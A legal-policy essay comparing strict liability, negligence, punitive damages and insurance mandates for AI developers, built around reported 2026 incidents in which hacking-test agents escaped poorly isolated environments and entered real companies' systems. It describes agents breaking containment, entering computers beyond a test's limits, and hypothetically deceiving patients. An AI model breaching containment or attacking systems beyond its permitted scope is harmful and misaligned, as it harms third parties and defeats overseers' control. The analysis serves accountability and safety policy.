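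The risk must also remain when everyone takes reasonable care, and the claim is weakest on this point. If a developer can prevent escapes by disconnecting the test machines from the internet, hacking tests are dangerous only when somebody runs them badly. Porcaro's best answer is that the barriers around a test are usually software too, and the test measures how well the model breaks into software. As models improve, the same barriers give less protection. OpenAI's case supports this answer better than Anthropic's does, because OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection that two companies had overlooked.

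To show that reasonable care would have contained the model, a developer has to describe that care, and the victim can then ask why the developer did not take it. A sensible claimant would therefore plead negligence and strict liability together.

Porcaro concedes that his proposal "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, and most hacking causes financial loss or data theft. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a digital attack has physical effects. A hospital whose ventilators failed in an attack would have a good argument on this point. Hugging Face would run into the same dispute over property damage as in a negligence claim.

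The remaining condition is that the activity is not in common usage. Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power, though he accepts that the risk condition is open to dispute. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities will soon spread to many developers, and under the Third Restatement an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous. Very few companies can test an unreleased frontier model today. Once freely available models can hack equally well, thousands of security teams may run similar tests, and the common usage condition will be harder to meet.

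Ramakrishnan raises another obstacle, which affects released models more than internal tests. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to businesses that sell dangerous things rather than use them. Selling a gun is not an abnormally dangerous activity, even though the buyer may shoot someone. A developer that releases a model can compare itself to the gun seller, but one that runs a hacking test is using the dangerous thing itself. The doctrine therefore fits harm that a test causes better than harm that a test found or missed.

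A court would probably still refuse to apply the doctrine on the facts of 2026, mainly because ordinary care would have prevented so much of the harm. A state legislature could apply it by statute without waiting for a court, which is one reason Porcaro recommends it.

A legislature could also choose a narrower rule. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) urged Congress to impose strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, for harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for harm from models acting on their own, for example by copying themselves out of a developer's control. Courts would then not have to decide whether AI development as a whole is abnormally dangerous, but the rule would help Hugging Face only if a court counted the breach as a model acting on its own.

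### Making the host and the user both liable

Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or running it. The victim could then collect the whole loss from either one, and the two could argue afterwards about how to share it.

This would change nothing for Hugging Face, because OpenAI was both host and user. It could help a victim when an outside contractor tests a model on the developer's servers, because the victim could sue the developer without first working out which company had left a connection open. It would help more when a criminal runs a scam through a cloud service and disappears. The cloud company, which is unlikely to be sued today, would then have to pay even if it knew nothing about the scam.

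A host with that much at stake would vet its customers and monitor their activity, much of which would be private and harmless. Porcaro does not address this loss of privacy. Indemnity clauses in contracts could also undo part of the rule's effect. Arnold, who also recommends joint and several liability, would limit these clauses so that the richest companies cannot pass their losses to partners who had no control over the model.

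### Treating the model's acts as the company's own

The July 2026 post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes a different rule, under which whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if the deployer had performed them. OpenAI would be liable as if it had deliberately hacked Hugging Face. This goes further than California's AB 316, because the model's act alone would make the company liable if the same act by a person would have been a wrong.

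Many wrongs depend on intent, so the rule needs a way to judge it. Under the post's proposal, the test would be whether the AI had the intent, even if nobody at the company did. Two Rhode Island bills would instead presume that the model had whatever state of mind the law requires and let the developer try to rebut that presumption. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, describes the test in a bill of this type as whether a human acting in similar circumstances would have had that state of mind. Rhode Island's *H 8052* (2026) would also bar developers from arguing in their defense that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

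Comparison with a human is the more practical of the two tests because a jury can apply it without a theory of machine minds. A person who obtained a stranger's credentials and used them to enter the stranger's servers would normally have meant to do so. But a human tester who honestly believed that a target was part of the exercise might not have meant to enter anyone's computer without permission. Anthropic could cite its models' written reasoning to argue that they believed this, and victims would respond with the evidence that the targets were real.

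Liability without fault appeals to victims mainly because it could fill the gap that negligence law leaves for financial losses. Fraud, for example, is an intentional wrong, and its victims can recover money even if they suffered no injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage, despite opposing the approach overall.

His objection is strongest where the alleged wrong is carelessness. We can sensibly ask whether a model meant to deceive someone, but it is harder to say whether a model that gave a wrong diagnosis was negligent. One could compare its error rate with that of competent doctors. But if nearly all competent doctors rely on the same model, their error rate is the model's, and the model can never fall below the standard. Hacking tests don't have this problem, because competent human testers attack only the systems they have permission to attack.

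The Rhode Island bills use a comparison of this kind as a defence. Victoria Gu, who sponsored the 2025 legislation in the state senate, said it addressed harm that "the user never intended", according to What's Up Newp (2025). That year's version, the Rhode Island legislature's *H 5224* (2025), would have let a developer defeat strict liability by proving that its model met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The 2026 version makes this an absolute defence to liability, including under the common law. As drafted, that could leave some victims worse off than they are today. If a developer carelessly gave its model a faulty database, and the model relied on it as sensibly as any human would, the developer might escape a negligence claim that it would lose under current law.

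Industry objects that the bill goes too far. Gilrein (2026), testifying for the trade association TechNet, warned that a developer that openly released a model could be strictly liable for injuries caused by someone else's version of it. He also objected that the presumption about mental states wrongly treats software as a person. The first complaint is serious, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on other people's machines, but it does not apply to internal evaluations, where the developer controls the model or chooses the contractor that does.

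The July post would extend its rule to criminal law, which is harder to defend. One commenter compared this to treating a dog's owner as if he had bitten the victim himself. Another pointed out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single offence by an ordinary employee, so treating the model as an employee would probably not have led to charges against OpenAI. If the aim is to make companies pay for safeguards, civil liability can largely achieve that.

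### Punitive damages for a near miss

Even under strict liability, a developer can largely ignore any damage from a catastrophe beyond what it could pay. Weil would charge for that excess damage in advance, when the same conduct causes a smaller accident. The developer would pay ordinary compensation for the accident plus punitive damages, an amount above the victim's loss that is scaled to the disaster it risked.

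The calculation might go as follows for an internal evaluation. All the numbers are invented.

A model escapes from a badly isolated hacking test and disables computers at a hospital and a software company. The hospital loses $3 million and the software company $1 million, so compensation totals $4 million.

The court then estimates the risk of catastrophe that the developer took when it decided to run the test. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, in which Weil sets out his formula, proposes that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model was capable of following it and the chance that it would have done so if it could. Suppose the route is an attack on the power grid that would cost $500 billion. If the two chances are 20% and 0.1%, the combined risk is 1 in 5,000, and the total punitive award equals the expected loss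 of $100 million.

Finally, the court divides the award between the victims. Weil's formula for each victim's share is

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, here $100 million. C_P is the victim's compensation, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. Weil thinks a court could usually estimate C_T from the harm actually done. The hospital suffered three quarters of the $4 million in losses, so it starts with three quarters of N, or $75 million.

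The last fraction adjusts for how closely the accident relates to the catastrophe. E_P measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and E_A is the average of that measure across all compensable harms. If a precaution that halved the hospital's expected loss would also have halved the larger risk, E_P is 1. If it would have cut the larger risk by only 10%, E_P is 0.2. The same failure of isolation harmed both victims here, so the fraction is 1 and the hospital keeps its $75 million. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach involved weakened safeguards and broken containment, the same failures as in the gravest scenarios. That would make it a strong candidate for such an award.

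One legal obstacle is that courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which excludes cases of ordinary negligence and strict liability. Weil would drop this requirement, and he thinks legislatures are more likely to do so than courts.

A legislature cannot remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio is 25 to 1 in the invented example and 200 to 1 in Weil's example, where a model deceives patients into joining a drug trial and each patient gets $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

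Weil says in his summary that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, which is slightly too pessimistic. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm had it succeeded. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that the potential harm in *TXO* was harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring strangers. The hospital could therefore point to what a grid failure would have cost it, but not to the rest of the $500 billion. This is a more serious problem for Weil than the ratio, since nearly all the loss in a catastrophe falls on people who are not in court. A civil penalty paid to the state might avoid the problem, but that would be a different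 policy from the one he proposes.

Proving the probability may be harder still. In the example, everything depends on the chance that a capable model would have attacked the grid, which nobody can observe directly. The award changes in proportion to that estimate:

| Estimated chance that a capable model attacks the grid | Combined risk | Punitive award | Ratio to compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
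| 1% | 1 in 500 | $1 billion | 250 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | $100 million | 25 to 1 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 500,000 | $1 million | 0.25 to 1 |

Two honest experts could easily disagree by this much. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make one because it has seen how the model failed. But he also says that the estimate must reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it made its decision, and that experts should not raise it because an accident happened later. The accident can still show experts which routes to study, but this restriction removes much of the jury's supposed advantage. A regulator can also revise a rule that was based on a bad estimate, while a jury's estimate becomes a judgment for a fixed sum.

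Weil admits that the scheme fails if developers expect few small accidents before a large one. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, so he stresses the adjustment for how closely the two are related. He would add compulsory insurance partly to deal with developers who expect no near misses.

### Benefits the developer does not capture

Ramakrishnan's broadest objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it receives only part of the benefit it creates. For example, a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine may spare the user a trip to hospital but earn the developer almost nothing. If the developer must also pay whenever someone uses such an answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was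 unreasonable, so it has less reason to make the model refuse.

An old reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close. Ramakrishnan counters that liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market, or at least reduced their supply. Weil's better reply is that government should reward developers directly for the benefits they create, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and leave them to pay for the harm. He notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies.

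Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. A general grant makes the developer richer, but it does not change what the developer gains or loses from answering one more question about medicine. To change that, the government would have to pay for particular answers in particular circumstances, and no agency could run such a scheme well. For released models, his argument is the stronger one. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would help, but courts would then have to separate those abilities from useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software, for instance, can help both defenders and attackers.

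Internal evaluations benefit the public mainly by producing knowledge of what a model can do, and a well-isolated test should produce nearly as much of it as a badly isolated one. To the extent that isolation works, a developer can avoid strict liability without giving up that benefit. If isolation cannot be made reliable, as Porcaro and Weil suspect, strict liability makes testing itself more expensive, including tests that the public would want. But a subsidy is much more practical here than it is for medical answers, because governments already run their own evaluations and an agency could pay for a specified test far more easily than for millions of helpful replies.

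## The case for liability based on fault

A negligence rule can protect useful tests without a subsidy, because a court can consider a test's benefits when it decides whether running the test was reasonable. This is one of the main reasons Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, would keep negligence as the principal rule for frontier developers.

He also values negligence because it covers more kinds of cases. Suppose a developer decides a model is too dangerous to release and gives a copy to an outside tester, and a spy on the tester's staff steals it and uses it to kill people. Products liability doesn't apply, but under negligence the victims can ask whether the developer checked the tester properly before handing over the copy.

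Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule of strict liability would be too broad. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into cryptocurrency wallets, the developer would have to pay for the thefts. A legislature could limit the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities, but an ability such as finding flaws in sophisticated code is hard to classify. He sees no way to do so except by asking how much harm the ability risks and what justifies releasing it, and a court would ask much the same in a negligence case. This argument is weaker for internal evaluations, because a statute could apply strict liability specifically to giving hacking tasks to a frontier model with its safeguards off.

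Courts will probably use negligence anyway. Calo thinks they are unlikely to impose strict liability, and he told Axios that victims would then have to show that a developer was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If Calo is right, Ramakrishnan's two proposed changes to negligence matter more than his defence of it. Ramakrishnan also wants regulation, partly because he fears that liability discourages developers from investigating risks.

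### A duty to prevent what would be a crime

Ramakrishnan's first change concerns losses that negligence law mostly doesn't cover, such as financial loss and emotional distress. He imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and says seemingly intelligent things about the markets. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader. Present law treats the developer of a fraudulent AI sales agent the same way, although most people would find the two cases obviously different.

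He argues that courts should recognise a duty to take reasonable care to avoid creating and releasing AI agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable human did it. If the developer had been careless, someone defrauded by an agent could then recover the money, and a child who suffered severe distress because a chatbot behaved sexually towards them could recover compensation.

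The duty is narrow for good reason. If developers had a general duty to avoid causing emotional distress, users could sue when a company retired a chatbot they had grown attached to. Some users described something like grief when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. A general duty not to enable fraud could expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit if a former pupil used what they had learned to commit fraud.

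The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a fraud victim to sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks the case against a developer is stronger, because the developer made the agent and the bank only hired the employee.

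A new model has no employment record, but an internal evaluation can provide a similar record. If OpenAI's agents had caused only financial loss in July, a victim could compare the warning signs in May to the employee's past behaviour. The precedent is limited because it comes from one state and a dissenting judge objected that negligence law excludes exactly that kind of loss.

Ramakrishnan also points to promises that leading developers made to governments, including voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. He argues that developers should not be able to deny responsibility for the dangers they promised to guard against. This argument is weaker because the legal doctrine he borrows normally protects someone who relied on a promise, and he accepts that a victim would struggle to show that they did.

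### The malfunction rule

A victim who is owed a duty must still prove that the developer was careless. The victim needs some evidence of carelessness before a judge will let the jury decide, and this often means obtaining the company's files and paying an expert to explain them.

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, a victim could get the case to a jury by proving that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, but it wouldn't have to, and the developer could present evidence of the care it took. He also describes a stronger version, in which the jury must find that the developer was careless unless the developer proves that it was careful.

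The rule extends a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In an English case of 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He won without having to show what the workers had done wrong, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone is careless. Some courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of the object. Ramakrishnan prefers to ask whether that type of accident ordinarily results from negligence, since a developer with complete control of a model may still have been careful.

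Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether the model's behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. They could also compare it with what the developer specifically intended the model to do. Ramakrishnan would accept leaving the term undefined at first, as American courts did with "defect" in the early years of products liability.

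A drawback of the rule is that victims who can reach a jury without a company's internal documents have less reason to look for them. Negligence suits make such documents public, and some studies suggest that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it has to pay. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make a victim with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects many victims to look anyway, because evidence of recklessness can bring punitive damages. That is plausible after a death or a large loss, but less so when the victim is a small company that would settle for its repair bill.

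### A company breached by another firm's test

Suppose a model escapes a hacking test and repeatedly enters a payroll company's database. It doesn't delete or damage anything, but the company spends $400,000 investigating the intrusions and protecting itself.

Ramakrishnan gives a similar example and concludes that tort law currently offers no remedy. He cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent thousands of unwanted emails to Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor interfered with how they worked. The federal hacking statute covers the cost of an investigation, but its requirement of intent would be an obstacle to the company's claim.

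Under the wider duty, a court would borrow the statute's prohibition without requiring intent from the developer. The developer would have to take reasonable care to stop its model from entering computers in ways the statute prohibits for a person. If it didn't take that care, the payroll company could recover its $400,000.

Ramakrishnan mostly describes this duty as applying when a developer releases a model, but the model here was still in testing. He clearly wants negligence to cover internal use, so a court would need to word the duty to include running a model as well as releasing it.

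The malfunction rule would then let the company take its case to a jury once it had proved whose model entered its database. But the outcome could depend on how a malfunction is defined. If the test is whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime, the developer could argue that its model honestly mistook the database for part of the exercise. That argument fails if the test is whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety, since everyone expects a hacking exercise to stay within its limits. The expectation test is therefore better for evaluations.

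Employees whose wages arrived a day late would probably still have no claim, because the model did nothing to them that resembles a crime. Neither change would help a company that cannot find out whose model attacked it. The malfunction rule would add little to Hugging Face's case, because OpenAI has already published much of the evidence. It would be most useful against a developer that had admitted the intrusion but disclosed nothing else.

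### Can negligence condemn the decision to proceed?

Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find that choice negligent. Weil relies on the same distinction when he complains that negligence cannot cover the decision to build or release a model.

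Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. His best authority is *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet drug case in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid wrote that if cricket could not be played somewhere without a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all. A comment to section 292 of the Second Restatement, which a federal appeals court quoted in 1983, also supports weighing a risk against the social value of the defendant's conduct as well as the way the defendant carried it out.

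Ramakrishnan acknowledges that some authority also supports Weil. According to the Third Restatement, when a victim claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent, a judge may consider the wider social effects and rule that the manufacturer owed no duty, in which case the jury would never hear the claim. Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would do this for a dangerous AI model, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but has not accepted the risk of releasing a model that may behave dangerously. He adds that under California's standard instruction, which does not include the economists' distinction, jurors simply consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

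Ramakrishnan has the better legal argument, although his cases support it less than the quotations suggest. The woman in *Bolton v. Stone* lost because the chance of a ball hitting anyone was so small. Drug companies run clinical trials, which give a court evidence of a drug's benefits and risks, but a jury deciding whether a hacking test should have gone ahead would have much less evidence.

The test in the earlier example is worth $5 million to the developer but carries $10 million of expected damage, however carefully the developer runs it. On Ramakrishnan's view, a court could find the test unreasonable. The developer could answer that the public gained at least another $5 million from learning what the model could do. A court may find that claim hard to check, but it can still consider it.

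Weil's point still holds for decisions about how many tests to run. A jury could easily find that Anthropic was careless to leave an internet connection open, but it is hard to imagine one finding that Anthropic should have run half as many tests because the rest taught it too little. Under strict liability, Anthropic would have a reason to consider whether the extra tests were worth running, since it would pay for every escape. This advantage of strict liability is small when good isolation prevents nearly all escapes and larger when each run carries a risk that nobody can remove.

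### When the damage exceeds what the developer owns

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for. In his example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, while the second carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but earns more if nothing goes wrong.

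Suppose the developer is worth $900 billion and the riskier release would earn it an extra $2 billion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost it everything, so its expected loss is 1% of $900 billion, or $9 billion, in both cases. It therefore chooses the riskier release for the extra $2 billion, even though this adds $40 billion to the public's expected damage.

Under negligence, the developer keeps its money if a jury finds that it took reasonable care, and the jury may be more forgiving if it chose the safer release. The jury's chances of finding it careless in this table are invented:

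| | Safer release | Riskier release |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if the release goes wrong | $1 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Expected damage to the public | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Developer's expected loss under strict liability | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Chance that a jury finds the developer careless | 50% | 90% |
| Developer's expected loss under negligence | $4.5 billion | $8.1 billion |

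The riskier release now costs the developer an extra $3.6 billion in expected liability, more than the $2 billion it would gain, so the developer chooses the safer one. A general counsel could also tell executives that thorough testing might save the company in court after a disaster, which it could not do under strict liability.

The argument depends on jurors noticing the difference. With these figures, the riskier release must raise the chance of losing in court by more than 22 percentage points to change the developer's decision. After a disaster on this scale, jurors might blame the developer whatever it had done, and then negligence would work no better than strict liability.

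Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how limited the benefit can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets, whose system might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, can spend $10 million on basic safety measures, which leave a 1% risk of catastrophe, $50 million on advanced measures, which leave 0.5%, or $200 million on comprehensive measures, which leave 0.1%. He says negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the advanced or comprehensive measures.

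His numbers support this for the advanced measures but not for the comprehensive ones. With basic measures, the developer's expected liability is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, so its total cost is $60 million. If the advanced measures guaranteed that it would win in court, its total cost would fall to $50 million, so it would upgrade. But the comprehensive measures cost $200 million, far more than the liability they would save. If courts required them, the developer would do better to keep the basic measures and accept that it would lose any lawsuit. The comprehensive measures are still well worth the money for the public, because they reduce expected damage from $2 billion under the basic measures to $200 million.

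A negligence rule probably leads a developer facing financial ruin to take more care than strict liability would, but the developer may still take far too little. Ramakrishnan himself calls the remaining problem severe.

### What reasonable care requires in an evaluation

American courts often consider industry practice when judging fault, but a common practice can still be careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Many tugboats didn't carry one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

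By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that every frontier developer relied on a single layer of isolation in the spring of 2026. A court would compare the cost of another layer with the harm it would probably have prevented. A monitor that stops a run when the model leaves the exercise seems comparable to the radio, since Anthropic installed one quickly.

Courts generally do not let a victim use a defendant's repairs after an accident as proof of carelessness, because doing so might discourage repairs. The victim can still use them to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant denies it. The restriction usually doesn't apply to repairs by others, so a company suing Meta could point to Anthropic's monitor more freely than a company suing Anthropic could.

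Kierans and colleagues argue that published standards can already carry legal weight even when they are voluntary, because courts may consult them when deciding what is reasonable. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the framework is a general guide to managing risk and does not explain how to isolate a hacking test, so it would not settle many disputes about containment.

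A developer's published safety framework may be more useful to a victim. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company's own rules do not set the legal standard, but a developer that had broken them would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful. This also gives developers a reason to promise as little as the statute allows.

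After the incidents of 2026, a careful developer running a hacking test with the safeguards off should probably do at least the following:

- check that the test machines cannot reach the internet, instead of relying on a contractor's assurance
- add a second barrier and a monitor that can stop the run
- confirm that the tasks can be solved, where this is possible
- if agents get somewhere they shouldn't, stop similar tests until someone understands how it happened

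OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking evaluations in July looks worst on the last point. Courts judge care by what a developer knew or should have known at the time, so they would probably treat Anthropic's January incident more leniently than the same mistake in October.

Ramakrishnan suggests that a legislature might go further after a catastrophe. A developer could face extra penalties, and its directors could be personally liable, if it had omitted a specific precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster. This would encourage developers to copy their rivals' best practices. It could also punish a developer that had reasonably chosen a different method, so the law would need to allow for equally good alternatives.

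### Inexpert juries and closed files

Some critics doubt that courts can apply fault-based liability to AI yet. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that the norms of AI are too new for society to rely on existing tort law, and Weil (2025) responds to him in *The Case for AI Liability*. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two law professors writing mainly about self-driving cars, feared that trials about fault would become expensive arguments over obscure engineering failures.

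Ramakrishnan answers that jurors don't need to understand how a model works internally. In cases about car design, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its decisions about what to sell, and how often people died in its cars. In cases about bad supervision by an employer, they consider the employee's training and record, not how the employee's brain works.

This answer works well for most of the 2026 incidents. A juror can understand whether a machine was connected to the internet, who was supposed to check, and what managers did after a warning. The answer is less convincing when a developer is accused of failing to invent a test. Honest experts may disagree about whether Anthropic should have thought of the exercise it never tried, and jurors would have little basis for choosing between them. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges may need to dismiss early many of the weaker claims over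 released models, and they could do the same here.

Waiting for settled norms can delay them, because court decisions help to settle them. Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

The other common objection is that victims cannot see what happened inside the company. Kierans and colleagues complain that developers disclose too little about their testing for outsiders to work out who is responsible for a harm. But once a judge allows a case to proceed, the victim's lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath, so secrecy is a greater obstacle to starting a lawsuit than to winning one.

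But documents are of limited use without someone to explain them. As Ramakrishnan points out, many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the developers, and some may still own shares in them. Independent testing organisations depend on the developers for access to models, which gives them a strong reason not to testify for a victim.

The basic malfunction rule lets a victim reach the jury without an expert, but the developer will still bring experts, and jurors who hear only one side's experts may well believe them. The stronger version of the rule would be much more useful to a small company breached by another firm's test, because the developer, which has the records, would have to prove that it had been careful.

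## The case for mandatory insurance

Liability gives a developer no reason to prevent damage it could never pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Supporters of an insurance mandate want developers to buy liability cover before anything goes wrong, so that developers that take more risks pay higher premiums.

### What a small developer would spend to avoid a large disaster

Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability with the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause a $200 billion catastrophe, but the example is also a good argument for insurance. The risk of catastrophe is 2% with no safety measures, 1% with basic ones ($10 million), 0.5% with advanced ones ($50 million) and 0.1% with comprehensive ones ($200 million).

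Under strict liability, the catastrophe would cost the developer its whole $5 billion. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 2% of that, or $100 million. Its total cost would be $60 million with basic measures, $75 million with advanced measures ($50 million for the measures and $25 million in expected losses), and $205 million with comprehensive measures. Strict liability alone therefore gives the developer a financial incentive to buy only the basic measures.

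Upgrading from basic to advanced measures costs $40 million and cuts the risk by half a percentage point. That is worth doing only if the developer has more than $8 billion at stake, because half a percent of $8 billion is $40 million. Upgrading again to comprehensive measures costs another $150 million and cuts the risk by a further 0.4 points, which is worth doing only if the developer has more than $37.5 billion at stake.

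Insurance can raise the stake if premiums track risk. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. The premium would be $200 million with basic measures and $100 million with advanced ones. The developer's own $5 billion would still be at risk, since the damage far exceeds the cover, so it would have $25 billion at stake in total and would choose the advanced measures. The table gives its total expected cost, in millions of dollars, for different amounts of cover:

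| Cover required | Total at stake | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 60 | 75 | 205 | Basic |
| $2 billion | $7 billion | 80 | 85 | 207 | Basic |
| $20 billion | $25 billion | 260 | 175 | 225 | Advanced |
| $35 billion | $40 billion | 410 | 250 | 240 | Comprehensive |

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests minimum cover of about $2 billion and estimates that private insurers could supply at most about $20 billion to one company. In this example, requiring $2 billion of cover does not change the developer's choice of safety measures. Even $20 billion is not enough to make it adopt the comprehensive measures, which are by far the best for the public. But besides setting a price, an insurer can refuse to sell cover until the developer adopts better measures.

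If the premium didn't track risk, the mandate would not achieve its purpose. With a flat premium of $200 million, the developer would go back to basic measures, because its choice would affect only its own $5 billion. But the insurer doesn't have to be very accurate. With $20 billion of cover, an exact premium would fall by $100 million when the developer upgraded to advanced measures, yet a discount of just over $15 million would be enough to make the upgrade worthwhile. Insurers may not achieve even that accuracy, since Trout concedes that they will struggle to tell a safe developer's technology from a dangerous one's.

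### Are the largest developers judgment-proof?

The best-known developers have far more than $5 billion. Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't.

OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Both were losing money, and much of their value lay in algorithms and in staff who could leave. They might have had to pay the bill by raising money from investors who had just seen the disaster.

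Trout used valuations from 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic about $60 billion. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, OpenAI could raise $20 billion by selling less than 2% of the company.

But a company's valuation depends on the profits investors expect, and the disaster that produced the bill would reduce those too. If OpenAI's valuation fell by 90%, to $140 billion, a $20 billion bill would equal about a seventh of the company's value and a $200 billion bill would exceed it. No developer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which, according to Weil, cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

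So the largest developers can probably pay for any harm that a private insurer could cover, and are judgment-proof only for much larger harms. This weakens the usual argument for making them insure. With $140 billion at stake, a developer in Ramakrishnan's example would choose the comprehensive measures without any insurance. Trout reached a similar conclusion, to his surprise. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident.

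He thinks competition and overconfidence are better reasons for a mandate. A company will pay for research that stops its chatbot from inventing facts, because that wins customers. It has less reason to fund research that makes a rare catastrophe less likely, since this wins few customers and rivals can copy much of what it learns. An accident at one company can also turn the public against the whole industry, but that company doesn't pay for the damage to its rivals' reputations. Founders of young companies also tend to be overly optimistic.

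Trout cites reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. This is decent evidence that developers spend too little on safety, but it doesn't show that an insurer would make them spend more. The incidents of 2026 help his case somewhat. Two companies failed to notice an open internet connection for months, and an insurer's inspector might well have tested it, since the insurer would have to pay for the consequences.

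Trout has an interest in the outcome because he is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which develops the standards, audits and risk models that AI insurers need. He says the company didn't fund the research. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue for the company's approach but admit that sophisticated models of frontier risk are still missing.

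### How a mandate would run

Weil would leave the government with the fairly simple job of setting the minimum cover for different circumstances and checking that insurers were solvent and treated people properly. Insurers would decide how dangerous each developer was. They could hire the specialists who would otherwise work for licensed certifiers, or pay an independent firm to do the assessment.

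The law would first have to define who must insure. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model bill on strict liability, offers one workable definition. It would cover general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A threshold based only on computing would be simpler, but it would miss a dangerous model trained with less computing.

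An insurer would base the premium on what it can observe before any loss: how much computing went into the model, how the model performed in capability and safety evaluations, and how widely the developer makes it available. Weil expects insurers to charge more when the evidence is ambiguous, so a developer could save money by making its systems easier to examine. For hacking tests, the insurer would presumably also ask who had checked that the test environment was isolated and whether a monitor could stop the test.

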